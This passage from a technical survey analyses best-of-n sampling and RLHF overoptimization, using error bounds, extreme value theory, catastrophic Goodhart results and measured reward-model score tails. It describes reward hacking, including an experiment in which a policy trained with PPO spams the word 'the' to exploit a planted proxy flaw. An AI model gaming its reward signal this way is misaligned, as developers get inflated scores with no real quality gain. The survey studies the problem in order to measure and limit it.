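Because no single error can exceed 1, the limit is slightly tighter. The worst case is a reward model that is completely wrong about its top 2% of responses and perfect on the rest. Its error on selected responses would be 0.078 at n = 4 and 0.73 at n = 64. If the same total error were spread evenly, it would be 0.02 at every n, and if it were all at the bottom of the ranking, it would be almost zero at n = 64. The audit result is 0.02 in all three cases, so the audit alone leaves fairly little uncertainty about the error on selected responses at n = 4 but a lot at n = 64.

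### Coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) expresses the guarantee in terms of *coverage*, which measures how well the base policy represents another policy's responses. The coverage coefficient is the ratio of a response's probability under the other policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over responses sampled from the other policy. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical and 100 if the other policy uses only the top hundredth of the base policy's responses, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

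Huang and colleagues' audit statistic is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error on the base policy's responses. They use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, to show that

mean error under a policy ≤ √(coverage coefficient) × root-mean-square error

Best-of-n has a coefficient of at most n, since n is the largest possible ratio. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 therefore limits the error on selected responses to 0.16 at n = 64, and the bound remains informative until n reaches 2,500. This bound is much stronger than the one from a mean absolute error of 0.02, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. A reward model that is completely wrong about 2% of responses has a mean absolute error of 0.02 but a root-mean-square error of 0.14. An auditor who can measure true reward should therefore report both.

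A reward model with a small root-mean-square error can still have a serious defect. Huang and colleagues prove this using an example with only three possible responses. With n = 1,000 and an audited error of at most 0.02, one response has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a true reward of 0.37, but the reward model gives it the maximum score of 1. This mistake adds only 0.0003 to the mean absolute error. Best-of-1,000 draws that response at least once 39% of the time and then always returns it, so the expected true reward is at least 0.25 below that of a policy that always gives the best response.

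A smaller sampling budget isn't always better, because the draws may not include a good response. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a better policy and bound how far it falls short. One part of the bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as the better policy's. If the base policy covers the better policy poorly, this requires more draws. The other part grows with √n, because a larger search turns up more of the reward model's errors. The budget that minimizes the bound depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, and a developer may know neither for a given prompt.

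Sriraman and Block argue that expected true reward is often the wrong measure, since developers usually observe only comparisons. They study the *win rate*, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base policy. A rare, terrible response barely lowers the win rate, because a loss counts the same however bad the response is. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best win rate any selection method can guarantee. But they agree with Huang and colleagues that best-of-n is open to reward hacking when n is too large. They propose instead drawing many responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M. This limits the multiplier to about M, however many responses the developer draws.

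Their analysis also uses rank accuracy to guarantee a minimum win rate. By the reward model's own scores, the winner beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1). The true win rate can be lower by at most n times the average pairwise error, which is 1 minus rank accuracy when there are no ties. With a rank accuracy of 98%, the guaranteed win rate peaks at 74% when n = 6, and by n = 64 there is no guarantee. If rank accuracy is below about 92%, the bound cannot guarantee a win rate above 50% at any n.

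Reward models can do far better than these worst cases. When Gui and colleagues tested a Skywork reward model on competition mathematics with the questions included, its rank accuracy was 0.812, too low for any useful guarantee. Best-of-n accuracy was still highest at n = 256, the largest n they tried.

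## Extreme value theory and the tail of the reward model's error

Worst-case bounds are loose because they let a reward model's errors fall wherever they would do the most damage. To predict more, we have to assume something about the errors. The simplest assumption, as in Gao and colleagues' example of random noise, is that the score is the sum of the true reward and an independent error. Independence means that good and bad responses have the same chance of an error of any given size. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n responses, which can score highly because it is unusually good or because its error is unusually large. The result depends on which is more common among the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, describes how large the errors get.

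### How the largest error grows

If a single error is below x with probability F(x), the largest of n independent errors is below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, because all n must be below x. The largest error is typically close to the level that one error in n exceeds. An exponential error with a mean of 1 exceeds x with probability e^(−x), which equals 1/n at x = ln n. A Pareto error with exponent 2 exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1), which equals 1/n at x = √n. For a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) derives a leading term of √(2 ln n) for the typical largest error.

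| Error | Largest, n = 1,000 | Largest, n = 1,000,000 | Gap to second largest, n = 1,000 | Gap to second largest, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 28 | 886 |

The sizes are leading-order figures. For normal errors they are a little high, since the true averages are about 3.2 and 4.9.

Among 1,000 normal errors, the largest exceeds the second largest by only about 0.3 on average, so a response with one extra point of true reward can easily outscore one with a slightly larger error. Among 1,000 Pareto errors, the average gap is about 28, so one extra point of true reward hardly ever changes which response scores highest. With more draws, true reward matters more in the normal case and less in the Pareto case.

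### The three limiting types

The largest error keeps growing with n (unless errors have an upper limit), but its distribution can settle into a fixed shape once we subtract a typical value and divide by a typical spread. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if it settles at all, there are only three possible families of shapes:

- **Gumbel**, with distribution function exp(−e^(−z)). Normal and exponential errors lead here.
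- **Fréchet**, exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z. Errors with a power-law tail, such as Pareto errors with exponent α, lead here.
- **Weibull**, exp(−(−z)^β) for negative z. This is the limit for errors that have a maximum and thin out like a power of the distance to it.

If the errors are exponential, the largest of n errors is below ln n + z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. *Weak Convergence (IA). Sequences of Random Vectors* (2016) derives the Pareto limit in the same way.

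A companion theorem describes every value above a high threshold, and not only the largest. Somavaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use this result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, to model rare losses. If the maxima have one of the three limits, then the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

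P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the *shape parameter* ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which a positive ξ means a power-law tail, a ξ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means a tail with an upper limit. For a Pareto distribution, ξ is 1 divided by the exponent. With σ = 1, the probability that an excess is larger than 10 is 2.8% at ξ = 0.5 and 0.005% at ξ = 0. At ξ = −0.5, no excess can be larger than 2.

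However, the Gumbel type includes both light and heavy tails. A lognormal error, whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed because the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, but it has a Gumbel limit and ξ = 0, like a normal error. Tails of the form e^(−x^δ) are also of the Gumbel type, and Majumdar and colleagues show that as n grows, the spread of the maximum shrinks if δ is above 1, stays constant if δ = 1, and grows if δ is below 1, where the tail is heavy. An auditor who estimates ξ as zero therefore doesn't know whether the errors are light-tailed.

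### What a very high score reveals

Suppose half of a policy's responses are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. A response with score s is either a right one with an error of s − 1 or a wrong one with an error of s. If p is the probability density of the error, the odds that the response is right are

odds = p(s − 1) / p(s)

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the odds are e^(s − 0.5), which grow without limit as the score s rises. For Laplace errors with scale 1, which have exponential tails on both sides, the odds are e, about 2.7 to 1, at every score above 1. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, which have power-law tails, the odds are ((3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²))², which approach 1 to 1 at high scores. The table gives the resulting chance that a response is right.

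| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | ~100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for any true reward with an upper limit. The result depends on the rate λ at which the logarithm of the error's density falls as the error grows. If λ grows without limit, as it does for normally distributed errors, the expected true reward of the top-scoring responses tends to the maximum. If λ settles at a positive constant, the expected true reward levels off at an average that weights each true reward r by an extra factor of e^(λr). If λ falls to zero, it returns to the ordinary average over all responses. Best-of-n converges to the high-score end of the calibration curve, so as n grows, its accuracy in this example tends to 100%, 73% or 50% in the three cases, respectively.

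The 73% plateau depends on the size of the errors as well as their type. Laplace errors with a scale of 0.25 give λ = 4 and a plateau of 98%, which a developer might be happy with. If only 10% of responses are right and the scale is 1, the plateau is 23%. By contrast, Student-t errors of any size eventually bring accuracy back to the base policy's.

Average-case statistics barely distinguish the three cases. Rank accuracy is 76% with normal errors, 72% with Laplace errors and 71% with Student-t errors. Increasing the standard deviation of the normal errors to 1.26 would also lower rank accuracy to 71%, but best-of-n would still tend to 100%.

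Convergence to these limits can be slow. With normal errors, about 3% of selected responses are still wrong at n = 1,000 and about 0.5% at n = 1,000,000, whereas a perfect judge would fail only 0.1% of the time at n = 10. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds a similarly slow rate by comparing the highest score among right responses with the highest among wrong ones.

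Under heavy-tailed errors, accuracy can start to fall at a small n. Gui and colleagues calculate that with these Student-t errors accuracy peaks at n = 11, and still peaks there if the errors are three times as large. Their formula for the decline implies an accuracy of about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 54% at n = 10,000.

They also show that the independent errors that can never cause a downturn are exactly the ones with a *log-concave* density, meaning that λ never decreases as the error gets larger. Normal and Laplace errors both have this property, so with either one best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, whatever the distribution of true reward. For any other error density, some task with only two levels of true reward has a calibration curve that falls somewhere.

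A small heavy-tailed component is enough to change the limit. If one error in 10,000 comes from a Student-t distribution and the rest are normal, nearly all of the very highest scores come from the rare component, and accuracy returns to the base policy's as n grows. But at n = 100, accuracy differs by at most one percentage point from its value with purely normal errors.

### Synthetic tests of the three-way result

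Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512, using 20,000 sets of responses for each of 162 settings. The settings combined three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error, and six correlations, from 0.5 to 0.95, between proxy and true reward. In their main test, true reward was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so its standard deviation was 1.

With normal errors, true reward rose all the way to n = 512 at every correlation. Laplace errors never produced a statistically supported downturn. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a downturn at all six correlations. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, true reward peaked at n = 12 and fell by 0.495 by n = 512. Raising the correlation to 0.95 delayed the peak to n = 32 and reduced the fall to 0.296, which is still a large loss for a proxy that would look excellent in most average-case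 audits.

Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom belong to the same heavy-tailed class, yet true reward never began to fall within the tested range. In theory, this is because the advantage over random selection eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30, so at practical values of n, how heavy the tail is can matter more than whether it is technically heavy.

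The distribution of the true reward also matters. Replacing the uniform true reward with a normal one reduced the number of settings with a downturn from 24 of 54 to 17, because the top scores then came from very good responses as well as from very large errors.

### True reward without an upper limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this competition by keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold indefinitely. For any true reward distribution with a finite mean and no upper bound, the expected true reward of the remaining responses grows without limit if the error is independent of true reward and has a tail lighter than exponential.

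For heavy-tailed errors, they prove that the expected true reward returns to its original average under three conditions besides independence. True reward must have a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them nearly always accounts for it. Finally, the tail of true reward must be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t, where t is the threshold. Without that last condition, high scores could come from excellent responses as often as from large errors.

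They tested these predictions by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536, using 100 trials per setting. True reward had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1. For those, the correlation between proxy and true reward was about 0.89, so most of the variation in scores reflected true reward. With normal errors, true reward kept rising. With lognormal and Student-t errors, it rose and then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. In the sixth, where true reward also had a fairly heavy tail, the peak came near the largest n tested. With Lévy errors, whose heavy tail gives them infinite variance, true reward stayed close to zero throughout. Lognormal errors caused overoptimization even though they have ξ = 0, so the classification by ξ does not by itself show which errors will cause it.

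### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues' main theorems concern RLHF with a KL penalty, which developers use partly to limit how much a policy can exploit the reward model by keeping it close to the base policy. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, staying close doesn't guarantee such a limit, because there are policies with arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

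The proof constructs the policy by slightly raising the probability of very high-scoring responses. Suppose the base policy's scores have a Pareto distribution with exponent 2. A response scores above a million with probability one in a trillion, and such responses score two million on average. If a new policy produces them once in 100,000 responses, its mean proxy reward rises by 20. The KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats, because so little probability has moved. Repeating the construction with a threshold of a billion gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. If the scores instead have an exponential distribution with mean 1, any policy that gains 20 points has a divergence of at least 17 nats.

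True reward hardly changes in the Pareto example because 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true reward is light-tailed under the base policy, a policy with almost no KL divergence from it can't have a much higher mean true reward. They call the combination of high proxy reward and little or no gain in true reward *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of true reward.

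It does not show that training will find such a policy. When the penalty has a fixed weight β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow, which could allow true reward to grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue informally that a policy can raise proxy reward by making hacked responses more extreme, which adds little KL divergence, while improving ordinary responses uses up the divergence the target allows. Once proxy reward is large, the policy can therefore gain more of it by giving up quality.

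The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. As β falls toward zero, the best policy's expected true reward grows without limit, provided that true reward has no maximum. This is because the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/β). Since the score is the sum of true reward and error, this factor is the product of e^(true reward/β) and e^(error/β). When errors are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore gets the same true rewards as one trained directly on true reward with the same β, and the errors only add to its KL divergence.

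This argument works only if the average of e^(error/β) is finite. For heavy-tailed errors, this average is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy. Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for all light-tailed errors, but exponential errors are a borderline case. With exponential errors of scale b, no best policy exists once β falls to b, so β can't be taken to zero. It is safer to read the theorem as covering only errors with tails lighter than exponential.

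Kwa and colleagues tested whether training could produce catastrophic Goodhart by using PPO on Pythia 1B, a small open language model. They took an ordinary reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times "the" appeared in the response. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses contained the word a very large number of times, and proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers built the flaw themselves and left the rewards unclipped; clipping them would have prevented the result. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can find this kind of policy when the error is heavy-tailed and easy to reach, but not that trained reward models have such errors.

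### Measured tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but they could have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed. On 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which are closer to what a real policy produces, Starling's scores looked approximately normal.

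Sampling can miss rare responses, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The search took 1,000 steps and found only modest gains on text that the language model would almost never write. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of mean proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence when n is about 1.7 million.

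This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but both are small and date from 2024 or earlier. A sample of 16,000 responses has only about a 15% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

Newer measurements are scattered and don't settle the question for current reward models. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 Skywork-Reward-V2 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely matched a normal curve. This agrees with the 2024 result and comes from a newer reward model, but it covers only two examples.

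*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every possible one-token response to a prompt. For all the reward models tested, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above average. This long right tail need not be heavy in the technical sense. The calculation also gives every token equal weight, but a real policy would almost never produce most of them.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and reported a wide range from light to heavy. They first rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses lie close to the maximum. All of these tails have an upper limit and a negative ξ, and the heavier a tail is in their sense, the more negative its ξ, so their heavy tails don't contradict the light-tailed findings. Their estimates do suggest that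 one prompt's tail is a poor guide to another's, which is a problem for any audit that pools scores across prompts.

### From the tail of the scores to the tail of the errors

All of these measurements describe scores, while the theorems about best-of-n concern errors. If errors are independent of true reward, we can fairly safely infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores, because heavy-tailed errors would sometimes give ordinary responses huge scores and so make the scores heavy-tailed too. Heavy-tailed scores don't imply heavy-tailed errors, because true reward might itself have a heavy tail, as the profits of a trading system do.

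Without independence, an auditor can learn very little from the shape of the score distribution. Scores can follow a normal curve exactly while every response in the top thousandth is worthless. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Gui and colleagues show that the top of the calibration curve depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers at each score. An auditor cannot see this ratio in a plot of all the scores together. They suggest plotting the scores of wrong responses alone. A wrong response's score equals its error if its true reward is 0, but the auditor needs to know which responses are wrong to make this plot.

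A reward model can produce approximately normal, light-tailed scores in one test and select bad responses in another. Kwa and colleagues found such scores for Starling 7B-alpha. Gui and colleagues tested the same model on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, using responses from four language models. Choosing by its scores was worse than choosing at random, and accuracy was 0.165 lower at n = 32 than at n = 1. The responses differ from those in Kwa and colleagues' measurements, so the tails may differ as well.

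A reward model's scores can also change from light-tailed to heavy-tailed while its ranking of responses stays the same. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) creates heavy-tailed rewards for its experiments by applying a power transformation that preserves the order of the scores. This doesn't affect best-of-n, but it could greatly alter training with a KL penalty, because that training depends on the size of the scores.

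Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function rules out catastrophic Goodhart. They also note that, strictly speaking, every language model with a limited response length has bounded scores, because it can produce only finitely many responses. They therefore treat a tail as heavy in practice if the scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. Squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 would remove the unlimited gains in KL-penalized training, but it wouldn't change the result of best-of-n.

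Bounds on scores and true rewards also conflict with the assumption that the error is independent of true reward. If both run from 0 to 1, the reward model can't overrate a perfect response or underrate a worthless one. The range of possible errors then depends on true reward, so theorems that assume independent errors don't apply directly.

Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that a weaker assumption isn't enough. In their example, true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling response with a large error, so raising the threshold doesn't make true reward grow without limit. (The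 paper gives the limit as 0, but the distributions it describes give 1.)

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Heavier tails in their reward models' errors could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depended on quality, with large errors tending to occur in responses that have features that lower true reward.

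## Errors that depend on quality, and why equal accuracy can hide opposite outcomes

If a reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of true reward, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, but it can if the errors depend on true reward. For example, a reward model might score good responses consistently and poor ones erratically, perhaps because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Some poor responses then score far too high, and best-of-n selects them. Two reward models can therefore have the same rank accuracy even though, as n grows, true reward keeps rising under one and collapses under the other.

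### A contest between right and wrong answers

Yano and colleagues analyse problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer among the n draws outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If a share p of the policy's answers are right, n draws contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. At large n, success depends on which of the two top scores grows faster as n increases.

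The start and the end of the accuracy curve depend on different properties of the scores. A second draw raises accuracy if rank accuracy on the problem is above 50% and lowers it if below. As n grows without limit, accuracy tends to 100% if right answers dominate the upper tail of the scores, and to 0% if wrong answers do. Together these conditions give four patterns.

| Rank accuracy | Upper tail dominated by | Accuracy as n grows | When this happens with normal scores |
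|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Right answers | Rises toward 100% | Right answers have a higher mean and at least as much spread |
| Below 50% | Right answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% | Right answers have a lower mean but more spread |
| Above 50% | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward 0% | Right answers have a higher mean but less spread |
| Below 50% | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% | Right answers have a lower mean and no more spread |

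In a borderline case, neither group dominates and accuracy settles at an intermediate value. Yano and colleagues expect this to be very rare, because normally distributed scores produce it only if right and wrong answers have identical score distributions. But independent Laplace and Student-t errors, as in the earlier example, always produce it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same four patterns, and called the fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". Its theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Suppose true reward is 0.5 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the scores and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected true reward then rises from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.30 at n = 3, falls below 0.03 by n = 40,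 and rises again to 0.32 at n = 1,000. But with normal scores, the calibration curve can change direction only once, so the four patterns cover every case except the borderline one.

### Where the two maxima cross

The largest of n normal scores is typically close to μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The mean adds a fixed amount, but the standard deviation multiplies a quantity that keeps growing, so a group with more spread eventually overtakes a group with a higher mean. Yano and colleagues find the crossing point by setting the two maxima equal (the subscript c is for correct answers and w for wrong ones):

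μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

They also base an early-stopping rule for sampling on n*. They describe n* as a rough estimate of when wrong answers catch up, not as the budget with the highest accuracy, and the two can be far apart.

### Two reward models with the same rank accuracy

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. Reward model A gives right answers scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Under reward model B both standard deviations are 1 and the gap between the means is 0.86. All four distributions are normal. The rank accuracy is then

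rank accuracy = Φ( (μ_c − μ_w) / √(σ_c² + σ_w²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The expression in brackets is 0.61 for both models, which makes both rank accuracies 73%. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a right answer.

| n | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 68% | 71% |
| 16 | 71% | 83% |
| 64 | 69% | 89% |
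| 256 | 64% | 93% |
| 1,024 | 57% | 95% |
| 4,096 | 49% | 96% |

If the true reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, model A's errors average zero in both groups. They are also normal, so their tails are as light as those of the independent errors that caused no trouble. They differ from those errors only because scores are 30% more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones. Model B's scores can be rescaled, without changing the ranking, so that its errors are normal and independent of quality, and its accuracy therefore never starts to fall.

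The difference is clearest at high scores. Under model A, an answer's chance of being right peaks at 73% at a score of 2.45, near the 95th percentile, then falls to 50% at 4.65 and 17% at 6. Under model B, an answer that scores 6 is right 99% of the time. Because model A's calibration curve falls after its peak, its best-of-n accuracy is highest at about n = 16.

The crossing formula gives n* = exp(1² / (2 × 0.3²)), or about 259. At that n, accuracy is well past its peak but still 64%, and it doesn't drop below 50% until n is over 3,000. The formula puts the crossing too early because √(2 ln n) overstates the largest of n normal scores. The two maxima meet where both are 3.33 standard deviations above their own means. About one normal draw in 2,300 exceeds that level, not one in 259. Yano and colleagues report good agreement between n* and the best budget in their simulations, but this example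 shows that the agreement isn't general.

The crossing point is also extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.3, n* would be about 268,000, and if it were 1.4, n* would be 23. An auditor would need very accurate estimates of both spreads to get a useful cap from the formula.

The result therefore depends mainly on the gap between the means at small budgets and on the spread at large ones, so light tails alone don't make a reward model safe. Rank accuracy still gives a fair idea of the result at n = 4, but by n = 1,024 two models with the same rank accuracy are 38 percentage points apart. This may be one reason why reward models of similar accuracy can lead to policies of varying quality, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found.

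### Dependence that shifts errors without spreading them

Not every kind of dependence is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, assume that true reward and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The mean true reward of responses that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

They require true reward to vary more than the error, which makes the fraction positive for every possible covariance. Mean true reward therefore keeps growing as the threshold rises. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it grows by 0.67 points per point of threshold if the covariance is zero, by 0.60 if it is 0.5, and by 1.00 if it is −0.5. They call this outcome benign because true reward keeps improving, even though its correlation with the score among responses above the threshold falls to zero.

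Joint normality explains the difference from model A. When true reward and error are jointly normal, knowing the true reward changes the expected error but not the spread around it. The fraction in the formula is also the slope of true reward against score over the whole distribution, so if the two are positively correlated overall, expected true reward still rises with score among the highest scores. An average-case audit would therefore correctly predict whether selection helps.

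The second example changes more than the expected error. True reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors are concentrated in the responses with the lowest true reward. As the threshold rises, mean true reward tends to 0, which is worse than with independent heavy-tailed errors, where it returns to the overall average.

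Majka and El-Mhamdi add that true reward falls faster when the error tail is lighter, since mean true reward above a high threshold m is roughly 1/m^α when the tail has exponent α and the smallest error is 1. The exponent matters this way only at a fixed threshold, because the share of responses above the threshold is also roughly 1/m^α. If a developer instead keeps a fixed, very small share of responses, the exponent makes almost no difference to their mean true reward.

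### Noisier scores for worse responses

Gui and colleagues extend the analysis of spread to tasks with more than two levels of quality. They assume the score is the true reward r plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ(r), which varies continuously with r. If σ(r) is largest at a single level of true reward, best-of-n converges to that level as n grows. If σ(r) is largest for the worst responses, best-of-n therefore converges to the lowest possible true reward, which is worse than selecting at random.

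The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s for a response with true reward r, leaving out a constant:

−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) − ln σ(r)

When s is very large, the dominant term is −s²/(2σ(r)²), which depends on the spread but not directly on the true reward. The true reward enters through the much smaller term s × r/σ(r)². At extreme scores, no difference in true reward can offset the advantage of a level with more spread, and true reward matters only between levels with equal spread.

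Gui and colleagues consider a reward model that multiplies the true reward by a random normal factor with a mean of 1, so the spread of the scores is proportional to the absolute value of the true reward. If true reward runs from −2 to 1, the spread is greatest at −2, and the true reward under best-of-n converges to −2. If it runs from −1 to 1, the spreads at the two ends are equal, and the highest scores go to the best responses. In their simulations of this symmetric case, true reward never began to fall. Noisy scores for very bad responses are therefore not enough to cause a failure if the scores for very good responses are equally noisy.

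They also simulated 12 settings in which the spread changes steadily with quality. True reward again ran from −1.73 to 1.73, so random selection gives an average of 0, and the noisiest level had about 7.4 times the standard deviation of the least noisy. When the best responses had the noisiest scores, true reward was highest at n = 512, the largest budget, in all six settings. When the worst responses did, there was a clear downturn in four of six:

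- The four settings with a downturn had correlations between proxy and true reward of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and true reward peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 respectively.
- The largest fall from peak to n = 512 was 1.94. No average can exceed 1.73, so this fall must have taken best-of-n below random selection.
- At a correlation of 0.8, rank accuracy was 0.828, yet true reward fell by 0.60 between n = 32 and n = 512. A fall of that size doesn't show that the result was already worse than random at n = 512, although the theorem predicts that it eventually will be.
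- At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95 there was no supported downturn within the tested range. The theorem predicts one at larger n.

A rank accuracy of 0.828 is higher than any that Gui and colleagues measured for real reward models in their mathematics experiments, so good average accuracy can't rule out this kind of failure. However, the simulated noise was deliberately tilted strongly toward poor responses, and the simulations don't measure how often trained reward models behave this way.

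### Scores from six real reward models

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in a public collection of language models' answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. The collection has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored the answers with six reward models: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, plus Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

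The paper reports detailed score statistics for three combinations of problem set and language model, which gives 18 comparisons of right and wrong answers across the six reward models. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16, and the two exceptions both involved Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

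| Reward model | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | Variance, right | Variance, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.42 | −0.86 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5.7 | 22 | 28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 11 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

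The same combination is common on individual problems. In 89% of problem instances, right answers scored at least as high on average as wrong answers. In 71% of all instances, wrong answers also had the larger variance. When both conditions hold, normally distributed scores produce a rise and then a fall.

Yano and colleagues take this as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice. The data show that wrong answers often have more variable scores, but not that they usually get the highest ones. Variance reflects very low scores as well as very high ones, and only the high ones affect best-of-n at large budgets. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, including all six in the table, the scores of wrong answers were skewed toward low values. Much of the extra variance may therefore come from wrong answers that the reward model correctly scored very low.

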